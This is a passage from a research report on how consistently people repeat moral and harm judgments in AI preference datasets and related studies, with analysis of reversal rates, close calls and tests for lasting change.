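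In the reactor pair, people rated one version 15 points more harmful on average, perhaps because it referred openly to ignoring warnings while the other presented the aim as producing more power. A person could reasonably think the first version more sinister. The way PluriHarms was built also raises doubt about whether paired prompts are equivalent. Its creators had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to plainly dangerous, and kept at most two versions of any original. Close matches in the final set are therefore likely to be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. A single researcher on Ghafouri's team decided which pairs were equivalent.

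The 16.7 percent therefore combines careless ratings, sensitivity to wording and some legitimate distinctions between prompts. It doesn't include day-to-day change, because each person rated both prompts in one sitting. It also isn't a reversal rate, because someone who moves from 95 to 60 has changed their rating a lot but still considers the request fairly harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two PluriHarms pairs. They report that about 13 percent, or two people, changed at least one rating by 15 points or more. They also report an average shift of 17.7 points between wordings. The survey adds little evidence because these figures are hard to reconcile: two people out of 15 could hardly move the group's average that far.

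### Identical replies with different scores

The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), does contain some identical items. For this dataset, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked with AI models and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The ratings measure overall quality, though many of the conversations concern values or controversial subjects.

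Among 683 pairs of closely matching items that the same person had rated, 136 (20 percent) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, and in 44 of those the replies also came from the same model. The researchers treat these 44 as the strictest test of stability, and interpret more than half of them as ratings that reflect no real preference. But they selected the cases because the scores differed. Without a count of identical replies that received similar scores, the 44 cases can't show how often people rate identical replies differently.

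It is also doubtful that most of them are repeats in the ordinary sense. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original ratings worked. Up to four models replied to a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each reply. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each further message. When someone wrote "thank you", the model could easily produce the same polite sentence twice, and the participant would have seen both copies side by side. Different scores for the two copies are still strange, but they don't show a person changing their mind over time.

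Some of the scores may not be judgments at all. Of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, four include a score of exactly 50. If the rating slider started in the middle, a participant who scored one copy of a reply and ignored the other would have left the second at 50. At least one example does seem to involve separate occasions, because a participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, and no single screen would have shown three replies from one model.

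According to the paper's main table, the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of pairs, almost three times the overall rate of 20 percent. The median apparently comes from a much larger pool than the 683 pairs listed beside it. The appendix describes this pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, in which 54.9 percent of scores differed by 15 points or more. The gap could also arise if a few very consistent people had contributed most of the pairs, but the appendix better supports the first explanation.

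The larger pool matches items by their prompts, so it seems to include pairs of different replies to the same message. Four replies to one message form six pairs, so the opening messages of PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply up to 48,000 such pairs. A participant who gives a good reply 90 and a poor one 40 is doing what the task requires, so the 56.4 percent is not good evidence that people's judgments are unstable.

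### Choosing between two AI replies

Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later but asked them to rate new conversations rather than the old replies, so this was not a proper retest.

The closest available study is still the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people preferred the same reply both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Participants were comparing answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, not making moral judgments, and only one answer in each pair used personal information. The researchers chose pairs in which this made a substantial difference, which should have made the choices easier than usual.

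The remaining 32 percent is an upper limit on how often people in this small sample switched sides, and the true share could be much lower. Participants could also answer "about the same", and someone who preferred one reply at first and later called the two equal counted as inconsistent. In the main part of the study, 18 percent of answers were ties.

People can be much more consistent when judging other properties of AI replies. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were, then rated some pairs again after a delay, with the replies in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. That is a lenient standard, but random ratings would meet it only about half the time. The ratings may have been consistent because judging similarity doesn't require an opinion about which reply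 is better.

Between-person agreement on harmful replies was 61 percent in BeaverTails. Unless people's propensities change, their average agreement with themselves cannot be lower than that, so no more than about 39 percent of repeated choices should be reversals. If wavering accounts for 40 to 81 percent of the disagreement, as in the table above, the reversal rate would be between 16 and 32 percent.

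This is an educated guess, and the range is wide because it is based on tasks as different as allocating kidneys and labeling insults. The BeaverTails figure also averages over easy and difficult pairs. Workers would presumably reverse few choices between a polite refusal and detailed instructions for a crime, and many more between two replies that are harmful in different ways.

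## Which answers are most likely to change?

People are most likely to change their answer when they value the two options almost equally. In the kidney studies, this explains much more of the inconsistency than carelessness does, although some people are clearly more consistent than others when they judge the same pairs.

### Close calls

The Bradley-Terry model predicts how quickly reversals should become rarer as the options move apart. Let d be the difference between the two options' scores. Substituting the model's formula for q into 2q(1−q), the chance that two independent answers differ, gives

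2 / (2 + e^d + e^−d)

| Score difference d | Chance of picking the higher-scoring option | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

Reversals become less common as the score difference grows, though slowly at first. Someone with a score difference of 1 has a real preference but still reverses their answer almost as often as someone with no preference. Beyond a difference of about 2, the reversal rate falls by more than half with each additional point.

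Boerstler and colleagues tested this prediction by calculating the score difference for each pair from a participant's fitted feature weights and comparing it with the stability of that participant's responses. On the disputed pairs, stability rose with the score difference, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.54. The ordinary correlation was 0.43, so the score difference accounted for a little under a fifth of the variation in stability. On the easy pairs, almost everyone was perfectly stable, which left little variation to explain.

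Tests like this can be circular. Random answers produce small fitted weights, and small weights make every pair seem like a close call, so an erratic person would automatically fit the theory. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but they fitted the weights partly to the repeated answers they were trying to explain. Keswani and colleagues fitted the weights only to pairs that were not repeated, but did not rescale them. They also found that people were less stable on closer calls. Stability was 4.3 percentage points higher for each additional point of score difference, after allowing for response time and for how many features the person relied on. Because each study avoids the other's main weakness, the close-call explanation is fairly well supported.

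This is only part of the explanation, though. The regression by Boerstler and colleagues implies an average stability of about 86 percent when the score difference is zero, whereas tossing a coin 18 times would give about 59 percent. Part of the gap arises because they fitted a straight line to easy and disputed pairs together, and because any estimate of a person's weights contains errors. But people may also break ties in ways that adding up features doesn't capture. For example, someone who sees two patients as roughly equal might always choose the one with dependents.

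### Carelessness

Inattention seems to explain little of the instability on the disputed pairs. Inattentive people should also have contradicted themselves on easy pairs, but in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, at most 1 percent of answers to an easy pair went against the person's usual choice. A random click goes against the usual choice half the time, so random clicks made up at most about 2 percent of answers. At that rate, they would account for only one of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability.

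Carelessness could have mattered more in the study by Keswani and colleagues, where about 6 percent of answers to the easiest pairs went against the person's usual choice. Random clicks might explain up to 6 of the 20 percentage points of inconsistency on the hardest pairs. The true figure may be lower, because even the easiest pairs had one feature favoring the less popular patient, and some people may have wavered over it.

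Response times are also evidence against carelessness, since someone who clicks without reading should answer quickly. On each disputed pair in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer when they went against their usual choice (averaging 11.4, 13.7 and 12.4 seconds) than when they kept to it (10.0, 9.1 and 9.1 seconds). The extra time also suggests that many of these people were torn between the patients rather than indifferent, though it can take a while to realize that one has no preference.

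The researchers also checked whether leaving out fast answers would raise stability. Across all six repeated pairs, stability was 93.1 percent with every answer included, 93.0 percent without answers given in under three seconds, and 92.1 percent without those given in under nine seconds. The differences were not statistically significant. This test is weaker than it looks because people answer easy pairs faster, so leaving out fast answers removes many easy pairs. That lowers average stability even if it also removes some careless answers. The comparison of response times within each disputed pair doesn't have this problem.

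Keswani and colleagues also found that answers were somewhat less stable when people took longer. But haste may have contributed to inconsistency in part of the sample. The 153 participants who were inconsistent both in their repeated answers and in their priorities, as inferred by fitting a model to each session, answered faster than the 55 whose answers were inconsistent but whose inferred priorities stayed much the same.

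*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) provides some indirect support for indecision as an explanation. It recorded how annotators read two AI replies before choosing between them. Annotators who disagreed with each other were more likely to have gone back and forth between the replies at least twice, while those who agreed were more likely to have re-read the text. The findings concern disagreement between people rather than changes of mind, but they suggest that some conflicting labels come from people who compared both options carefully.

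### Conflicting features

Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that answers change because people lose track when the options differ in many ways. The patients differed on all five features in one of the easy pairs and in all three disputed pairs, yet people's answers were far more stable on the easy pair.

Among the pairs that Keswani and colleagues repeated, people were most consistent on two in which all eight features differed but seven favored the same patient. They were less consistent on two pairs in which only four features differed, with two favoring each patient. Pairs seem to be hard when their features favor different patients, regardless of how many features differ.

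The number of features a person relies on may matter more. Keswani and colleagues measured it with entropy, which is 0 for someone who uses a single feature and rises by about 0.69 each time the number of equally weighted features doubles. For pairs of similar difficulty, stability was about eight percentage points lower with each doubling. Someone who looks only at years of life gained can easily apply that rule the same way every time, while someone who also considers dependents, waiting time and past crimes has more opportunities to weigh them differently.

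The causation could also run the other way. A model fitted to a person's erratic answers tends to spread weight over features the person never used, so inconsistency can make a decision process look complicated. The entropy result is therefore weaker evidence than the finding about conflicting features, which the researchers built into the pairs in advance.

### Stated preferences, disagreement and conviction

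The simplest way to find out whether a comparison is close is to ask the person making it. In the small retest of chatbot replies in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called a reply "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9 percent), while those who had called it "slightly better" preferred it again in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent). The researchers then used only the "much better" judgments to test their models.

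The gap is in the direction the close-call explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak. If strength of preference made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in six. Some of the gap may also come from people who switched to "about the same". That switch counted as inconsistent, and it is a smaller change from "slightly better" than from "much better".

Answers are also more likely to change when raters disagree with each other. In the hate speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues, how often people agreed with each other about a text had a correlation of 0.62 with how often they agreed with themselves. Some correlation is inevitable, because people who waver over a text will also disagree with each other about it. But disagreement doesn't always indicate wavering, since people can also hold firm and opposite views.

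If the same relationship holds for other judgments of harm, people should change their answers most often about requests that are neither harmless nor plainly dangerous. *PluriHarms* found the most disagreement about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of its range of harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. Nobody has asked the same raters about these prompts again, so the prediction is untested.

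Unstable items are harder to spot from their wording. Abercrombie and colleagues found that text length, insults, political terms, quotations and references to social groups were each of little help in predicting how consistently people labeled a text. With only 96 texts, the researchers could have missed modest effects, but their results don't support searching for particular words to find unstable items.

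Moral conviction also predicts stability, but only slightly. In the five attitude studies mentioned earlier, 1,395 people gave their opinions twice, from a few days to two months apart. For attitudes that people based strongly on their moral beliefs, two people who were ten points apart at first were still about 8.5 points apart later, on average, compared with about 7.3 points for attitudes based only weakly on those beliefs. Conviction explained only about 2 percent of the variation in later attitudes, and for a few topics, such as coffee and recycling, attitudes held with more conviction were less stable.

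The effect depended on whether the individual saw the issue as moral, and it was no stronger for topics that most people moralized. This finding is probably less useful for preference pairs, because most of the topics were single things to be for or against, such as same-sex marriage or fast food. Someone can be deeply convinced both that doctors must never kill and that they must save as many lives as they can, and be torn when a dilemma sets these convictions against each other because they hold both so strongly.

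### People or pairs?

Many participants in the dilemma study reversed a verdict, and most of them reversed only one or two, so a developer probably couldn't eliminate most reversals by removing a few unreliable people. Personality tests didn't identify unreliable participants either. Scores for open-minded thinking were unrelated to reversals. People who enjoyed thinking hard reversed slightly more often, and those who did well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers reversed slightly less often.

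Ghafouri and colleagues found similar results with the 100 PluriHarms raters. Demographic, political, psychological and behavioral information explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent the raters were. They also report that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. The same kind of information predicts the ratings themselves slightly better. In the original PluriHarms analysis, raters' traits accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in how harmful they judged the prompts to be, or about 7 percent when the model also included combinations of traits.

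Ghafouri and colleagues did find that more inconsistent raters tended to be more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating. This correlation may be partly an artifact of the scale. A person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, however little thought they give to each prompt.

People still differ in ways these traits don't capture. In the hate speech study, participants' agreement with themselves had a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points, or about 10 without the person who scored only 20 percent. If everyone had been equally consistent, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 4 points over 96 texts. But in the offensive-language study, the 16 annotators' scores varied only a little more than expected by chance.

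In the kidney studies, some people's answers were also more stable than others'. On each of the three disputed pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, between 15 and 23 participants chose the same patient every time, while eight or nine had a stability below 70 percent. After allowing for how close each call was, participants' stability still typically differed by about ten percentage points on the closest calls. Keswani and colleagues found that, after allowing for difficulty, response time and the number of features used, more of the remaining variation lay between people than between pairs.

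These findings are consistent with each other if whether a choice is close depends on both the person and the pair. In the kidney pair described at the start of the report, one patient would gain 20 years of life and the other 10. That choice is easy for someone who cares only about years gained, but it may be hard for someone who also cares about dependents and time on the waiting list. A person who finds this pair hard may find a different pair easy, so a general label such as "unreliable rater" explains little. Developers also can't assume a pair is a close call for a particular person just because other people disagree about it.

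### Why another answer may tell so little

Most contradictions occur on close calls, so the pairs that developers flag because a person contradicted an earlier answer will mostly be close calls. One more answer to such a pair reveals very little about which option the person prefers.

Suppose someone picks their preferred option 55 percent of the time, and we have no other evidence of which option they prefer. Their first answer then has a 55 percent chance of being right. If a second answer matches it, that chance rises only to 60 percent. If the second answer conflicts, the chance falls to 50 percent for either option, and a third answer that breaks the tie has only a 55 percent chance of being right. For someone who picks their preferred option 86 percent of the time, two matching answers have a 97 percent chance of being right. Asking again therefore helps most when someone with a strong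 preference has picked the other option by mistake, but such mistakes will be a minority of the contradictions.

Flags based on a model's predictions may pick out different pairs. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated how morally acceptable an action was in situations described with images and text. An AI model rated the same situations, and the software asked people to reconfirm any rating that differed from the model's by at least one point on a five-point scale. This happened in 24 percent of 21,977 situations, but people changed their rating in only 6.9 percent of those cases. Some may have confirmed out of habit or a wish to seem consistent. Still, the low rate of change suggests that disagreement with a model is a poor sign that a person is unsure.

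Close calls are more useful for working out a person's general priorities. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult pairs provide the most information about where someone's choice switches from one patient to the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical information that one answer provides about the score difference is q(1−q). This is half the reversal rate, so it is greatest when the options are tied. Repeated answers to a close call can therefore help a developer estimate how much weight the person gives to an extra dependent relative to extra years of life, even if they never show which of the two patients the person would rather save.

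## Do repeated answers settle down or keep fluctuating?

Most people who reverse a moral verdict seem to be fluctuating around a fairly stable leaning rather than changing their minds for good. Their answers become only slightly more consistent over a few weeks. The evidence is thin, because researchers have seldom asked the same people the same moral question more than twice.

### Why two answers are not enough

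Two rounds of answers can't show whether people have settled on a view or are still fluctuating. Suppose 14 percent of people reverse their verdict on a dilemma from one week to the next. They may have found a good reason to change sides and will now stay there. But the same 14 percent would also appear if nobody's view changed and everyone picked their favored side about 92 percent of the time.

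A third round can tell them apart. If people changed their minds for good, almost none of those who reversed will go back to their first answer. If each answer is a fresh draw with the same propensity q, half of them will. There are two ways to reverse and then return. The sequence A, B, A has probability q × (1−q) × q, and the sequence B, A, B has probability (1−q) × q × (1−q). These add up to q(1−q). The chance of a reversal between the first two answers is 2q(1−q), so the share of reversals followed by a return is

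q(1−q) / 2q(1−q) = 1/2

This holds even for someone with a strong leaning. Someone who picks A 90 percent of the time will nearly always go back to A after answering A and then B. But they are equally likely to answer B and then A, and will then nearly always stay with A. The two cases balance for any q, so the result also holds for a group of people with different leanings.

In practice, reversals are probably a mixture of lasting changes and fresh draws. If a share L are lasting and half of the rest return to the first answer, the share that returns is R = (1 − L)/2, so L = 1 − 2R. For example, if 40 percent of people who reversed went back to their first answer, about a fifth of the reversals were lasting.

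People might also start unsure and become firmer as they work out what they think. Suppose someone picks A with probability 0.6 the first time, 0.75 the second time and 0.9 the third. The chance of a reversal falls from 45 percent between the first two answers to 30 percent between the last two, and only 37 percent of the early reversals are followed by a return to the first answer. A return rate below one half can therefore mean either a lasting change or that answers are settling down, so it helps to check whether reversals are also becoming rarer.

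| What is happening | Reversals followed by a return | Reversal rate in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws from a fixed leaning | Half | Unchanged |
| Lasting changes of mind | Almost none | Falls only if reasons to change run out |
| A leaning that becomes firmer | Fewer than half | Falls |

The test assumes that people don't copy their earlier answers. Someone who repeats last week's answer from memory will look like someone who has permanently changed their mind, and so will someone whose passing mood lasts from one round to the next.

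### A third round of moral dilemmas

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the 288 people in their dilemma study back for a third round, six to eight days after the second, and 241 completed it on time and passed the attention check. The researchers wanted to know whether people had reversed their verdicts for reasons, such as further thought or a conversation with a friend. They expected reasoned changes to last, and cited Horne and colleagues (2015), who studied people revising a moral judgment that conflicted with a principle they accepted.

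Answers were slightly more consistent the second time around:

| | Rounds 1 to 2 | Rounds 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest correlation | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ratings that changed at all | 49% | 43% |
| Verdicts reversed, all dilemmas | 14% | 12% |
| Verdicts reversed, Gas | 20% | 16% |
| Verdicts reversed, Baby | 12% | 10% |
| Verdicts reversed, Transplant | 8% | 6% |

This could mean that answers were settling, but it could also result from dropout. The 47 people missing from the third round include 21 who failed its attention check and may have been answering carelessly all along. Either way, people who had already judged each dilemma twice still reversed about one verdict in eight.

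Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether the early changes had lasted by comparing odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The odds of changing a rating between the second and third rounds were 3.11 times higher if the person had already changed it between the first and second. For reversals, the odds were 4.94 times higher. They concluded that the changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that people had made them for reasons.

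That conclusion is fair as far as it goes. If everyone had the same small chance of a lasting change each week, a person who had just changed would be no more likely than anyone else to change again, and the odds ratio would be about 1. But an odds ratio above 1 doesn't require unusually changeable people. Fresh draws produce one too, even if everyone has the same q. A reversal is a sign that one of the two answers was the person's less common one, and if it was the second, another reversal is likely. With two options and a reversal rate of D, fresh draws give an odds ratio of

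2/D − 3

which is about 11 when D is 14 percent.

The observed ratio of 4.94 is less than half of that. It implies that about a third of reversals were followed by another reversal, while about 9 percent of verdicts that had held steady were then reversed. A third is well above zero but below the half expected if each answer were a fresh draw, so some early reversals may have been lasting, or some people may have been settling.

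This rough estimate is probably too low, for two reasons. The published odds ratio adjusts for differences between participants and between dilemmas, which usually shrinks the ratio. And some people who reversed will have answered "Neither" in the third round, which doesn't count as going back. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't report the share of people who returned to their first verdict, which would settle the question. Their data should contain about 200 early reversals from people who completed all three rounds, enough to estimate that share to within about seven percentage points.

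The researchers tried two other ways of detecting reasoned change. If reversals came from reflection, reflective people should reverse more often, but the personality tests showed little sign of this. People who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of thinking had 1.18 times the odds of reversing, which would raise a 14 percent reversal rate to about 16 percent. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the test of resisting tempting wrong answers had 0.84 times the odds, which would lower the same rate to about 12 percent. Neither result deserves much weight, especially the first, because people's answers to the five questions about enjoying thinking were not very consistent with one another.

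When asked, 46.5 percent of participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and 16.2 percent said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. This smaller group accounted for about 19 percent of reversals in both weeks, only slightly more than its 16 percent share of participants. People often misjudge why they changed their answers, so this isn't conclusive, but it gives little reason to think that reflection caused many reversals.

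### Kidney choices over several sessions

Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in how people made their choices across up to five sessions per person. They fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, then split participants at the median twice, once by how consistently they answered the six repeated pairs and once by how well the models of their different sessions agreed.

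The 196 people whose answers to the repeated pairs were more consistent relied on fewer features over time. Entropy, which measures how widely a person spreads weight across features, had a correlation of about −0.2 with the session number. These people increasingly based their choices on whatever they cared about most, such as the years of life a patient would gain.

The other 208 people kept using many features. For 55 of them, the weights stayed much the same from session to session, as one would expect if they had a fixed leaning and wavered around it. For the remaining 153, the weights kept shifting.

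The evidence that these 153 people's priorities moved steadily in any direction is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the amount their weights had shifted. But the measure adds up all the changes so far, so even someone whose weights went back and forth between the same two positions would score higher every session. Some of the movement is also estimation error, particularly for people who answered erratically.

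A better test is whether models of the same person agree less when the sessions are further apart. Agreement should fall with time if people's priorities drift, but not if they fluctuate around a fixed set. It fell only slightly, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions. Some of that decline may come from people simplifying their rules, since a rule based on two features will increasingly differ from an earlier one based on five.

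Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations for the simplification. People may start by considering everything, learn through practice which features matter to them, and end up with a better-formed view. Psychologists call a preference that someone forms while answering a constructed preference. Alternatively, people may get tired and ignore most of the information to save effort. The later answers are more trustworthy if people are learning, and the earlier ones are if people are tired. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

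The timing of the change might help distinguish fatigue from learning. Fatigue should build up during a session, which lasted about 22 minutes, and mostly wear off before the next one two days later. Anything a person has learned should still be there then. This wouldn't rule out growing boredom with the study as a whole, though. A third possibility is that people made fewer erratic choices, which would lower entropy even if their priorities stayed the same.

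One finding looks like an effect of fatigue. For the 153 people with shifting weights, a model trained on one session made more errors the more questions they had answered since that session. This happened for three of the four possible training sessions, including the fourth. Only one session followed the fourth, so in that case the errors rose within a single session, which is easier to explain by tiredness than by a change in moral views.

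Response stability, the usual summary of repeated choices, can't show whether a person's answers settle down. Over 18 answers, someone who picks the same patient with probability 0.86 every time will score about 86 percent. Someone who tosses a coin for the first five answers and then gives the same answer 13 times will score about the same. Readers could tell these two people apart only if researchers published the order of the answers.

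### Lasting change in opinion surveys

Survey researchers have studied the same problem with far more people, though over years instead of weeks. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. They compared how well people's first and second answers predicted their third. Both should predict it equally well if people fluctuate around a fixed leaning, but the second should predict it better if changes last.

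The second answer's share of the predictive weight would be 0.5 if answers only fluctuated and would approach 1 if all change were lasting. For most of the 183 questions and scales, the share was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183, there was no evidence of any lasting change.

Answers to a question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape showed more sign of lasting change than answers to three-quarters of the other questions. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. At the third interview, 147 of them kept the new answer and 110 went back. If nobody had changed for good, about 129 would have kept the new answer, so Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample.

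That estimate is slightly too low, because it includes people who changed for good among those expected to split evenly. The formula L = 1 − 2R, with R = 110/257, gives about 14 percent of the changes as lasting. That is 37 people, or 1.6 percent of the sample, and chance could easily move the figure by 30 people in either direction. The conclusion is still that most people who changed their answer about abortion hadn't changed their view.

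*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reached a similar result with a different statistical method. It split the same survey into 536 sets of three interviews, each covering one question or scale. A model of a fixed leaning with temporary fluctuation fitted better in 71 percent of the sets, a model of lasting change fitted better in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three items showed lasting change in every group of respondents: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar. These are habits or possessions, which tend to last for practical reasons.

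But moral opinions can change for good. Kiley and Vaisey found signs of lasting change on all six questions about gay rights, at a time when leading American politicians were changing their public positions on same-sex marriage. They also found signs of it on the morality of premarital sex and sex between teenagers. On some other questions, lasting change was concentrated among people aged 30 or younger. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also argues that short panels miss real change, citing evidence from long-running surveys that people's attitudes and values shift after major life transitions.

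If only one or two percent of people permanently change their view of a moral issue in two years, such changes could hardly explain why 14 percent of dilemma verdicts reverse in a week. One weakness of this comparison is that most adults formed an opinion about abortion long ago, but few have ever considered whether to redirect poisonous gas toward a stranger. People might well change their minds permanently soon after they first think about a question, and seldom after that.

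A fixed leaning also doesn't imply a firm opinion. In these models, someone who answers at random has a fixed leaning of 50 percent. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. The three-round test can't distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who cares deeply and is evenly torn, because both will return to their original answer after half of their reversals. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* addresses part of this problem by using 544 questions from 10 panel surveys to separate durable opinions from answers formed on the spot.

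Kiley and Vaisey note that if people sincerely changed their views between every pair of interviews, their answers would look the same as temporary fluctuation. Three answers can therefore show that a change didn't last, but not that it was insincere at the time.

### Separating wavering from change with correlations

The return rate works for answers with two options. For ratings on a scale, researchers can use a method that Heise proposed in 1969, which Hout and Hastings (2012) describe in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*. Temporary wavering lowers the correlation between any two rounds by the same amount, however far apart they are. Lasting changes accumulate, so they lower the correlation between the first and third rounds the most. If r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃ are the correlations between the numbered rounds, then

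reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Reliability here is the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between people's views at the time. Dividing r₁₂ or r₂₃ by it gives the correlation between people's underlying views in those two rounds, without the wavering.

The dilemma study provides two of the three correlations, 0.66 and 0.74. The table shows what different values of the missing one would mean.

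| Correlation, rounds 1 and 3 | Reliability | Underlying views, rounds 1 to 2 | Underlying views, rounds 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The same two published correlations fit both rows. In the top row, wavering explains most of the inconsistency, and people's underlying views change a little in the first week and not at all in the second. In the bottom row, people don't waver, so every change of rating reflects a real change of view.

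Hout and Hastings applied this method to the General Social Survey. For questions about abortion and adult sexual behavior, reliability was between 0.76 and 0.90. So even on some of the most familiar moral issues in American politics, temporary fluctuation and other errors accounted for 10 to 24 percent of the variation in answers, after allowing for lasting changes of view. Reliability was lower for questions about gender and family, with a median of 0.62.

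*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that the method's estimates can vary widely from sample to sample and can be badly wrong if views change in a slightly different way than the model assumes. Hout and Hastings obtained a reliability of 10 for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, although the highest possible value is 1. This is probably because a new president took office between the second and third interviews, so people were no longer judging the same administration.

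Heise's method also assumes that reliability is the same in every round, which means assuming that answers don't become steadier. If reliability does change, the formula gives only its value in the middle round. Researchers who want to know whether moral judgments become steadier with repetition therefore need at least four rounds of ratings, so that they can calculate reliability separately for the second and third rounds and see whether it rose.

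### Varying answers on purpose

Experiments with economic choices suggest that some people vary their answers deliberately, whereas the explanations for fluctuation so far have assumed that people would give the same answer every time if they could. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments. Others came one after another, and the researchers told participants in advance that the question would be repeated.

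Agranov and Ortoleva's later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports that 71 percent of participants gave different answers even when a question was repeated consecutively, which neither forgetting nor a change of mood can explain. People who varied their answers to consecutive questions also tended to vary them when the repetitions were far apart. They changed their answers almost entirely on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that this tendency is a fairly stable trait, since people in their experiments who varied their answers in one kind of task also tended to do so in others.

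*Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) discusses one proposed motive for deliberately varying answers, which is to minimize regret. Someone who can't decide between two gambles may choose each some of the time to avoid being entirely wrong. This motive should be weaker when the choice is between invented patients, because the people choosing have nothing to win or lose. But someone who thinks two patients have equal claims to a kidney might still vary their answers deliberately, because they feel that always choosing the same patient is unfair.

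Deliberate variation would show up differently in the three-round test. Someone who alternates on purpose will return to their first answer more than half the time, because each answer depends on the last. They may have a stable view that both patients deserve a chance, but repeating the question will never produce a single answer to use as a label.

### When repetition makes people more consistent

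Some experimental evidence suggests that people settle. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 sets of gambles five times, without feedback. Participants could put off a choice at a small expected cost. More participants' choices fitted a consistent ranking of the gambles at the end than at the beginning. They had learned nothing new about the gambles, so the improvement must have come from practice in making the choices.

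This supports the idea that people can work out their preferences by choosing, but it is only indirect evidence about moral judgment. A person could rank options consistently within each round and still change answers between rounds, by following one ranking on the first day and another on the second. Gambles also have amounts and probabilities that a person can learn to compare. Practice may help less when the difficulty is deciding how many years of life an extra dependent is worth.

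Being asked can also change what people think. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part in one round of the survey affected later answers to at least some questions. According to Kiley and Vaisey, an interview may prompt people to form a definite opinion, look for information, or notice that their views are unusual. The resulting change would be real and could last for years, but people who had never taken the survey would not share it. Likewise, a rater who has compared hundreds of harmful replies may settle on a rule, such as always preferring the shorter one, that they would not have used for the first pair.

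## How should the question be put the second time?

The best way to ask again depends on what the researcher wants to know. To measure how much a person wavers, researchers can present the pair again without saying that the person has seen it before (a blind repeat). To learn what the person thinks after noticing the conflict, they can show the conflicting answers and ask again (a confronted repeat). Researchers who want both should do the blind repeat first, because a person who has seen the conflict can no longer ignore it.

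### Hiding the repeat

Memory is the main threat to a blind repeat. Suppose a person remembers and copies their first answer with probability m, and otherwise decides afresh. The chance that the two answers differ then falls from 2q(1−q) to

(1 − m) × 2q(1−q)

Someone with q = 0.86 who copies their first answer half the time will give a different answer the second time in 12 percent of cases instead of 24. A researcher who didn't know about the copying would conclude that this person picks their favored option 94 percent of the time.

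Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions, shuffled their features, and hid the repeated kidney pairs among dozens of new ones. Swapping also exposes people who click on the same side whenever they are unsure. Their answers look perfectly consistent if the patients stay in place but contradict each other every time the patients swap, and researchers who record the positions can trace the contradictions to this habit. Abercrombie and colleagues likewise shuffled the "hateful" and "not hateful" buttons in their hate speech study.

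Changing names between rounds, as the dilemma researchers did, works for stories about invented people, provided the new names don't suggest a different age, sex or ethnicity. Rewording is riskier, because a changed answer may be a response to the new wording, for example when a developer paraphrases a chatbot's reply to disguise a repeat. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people on differently framed versions of moral cases and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. It's safer to keep the wording the same and hide the repeated pair among others.

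### How long to wait

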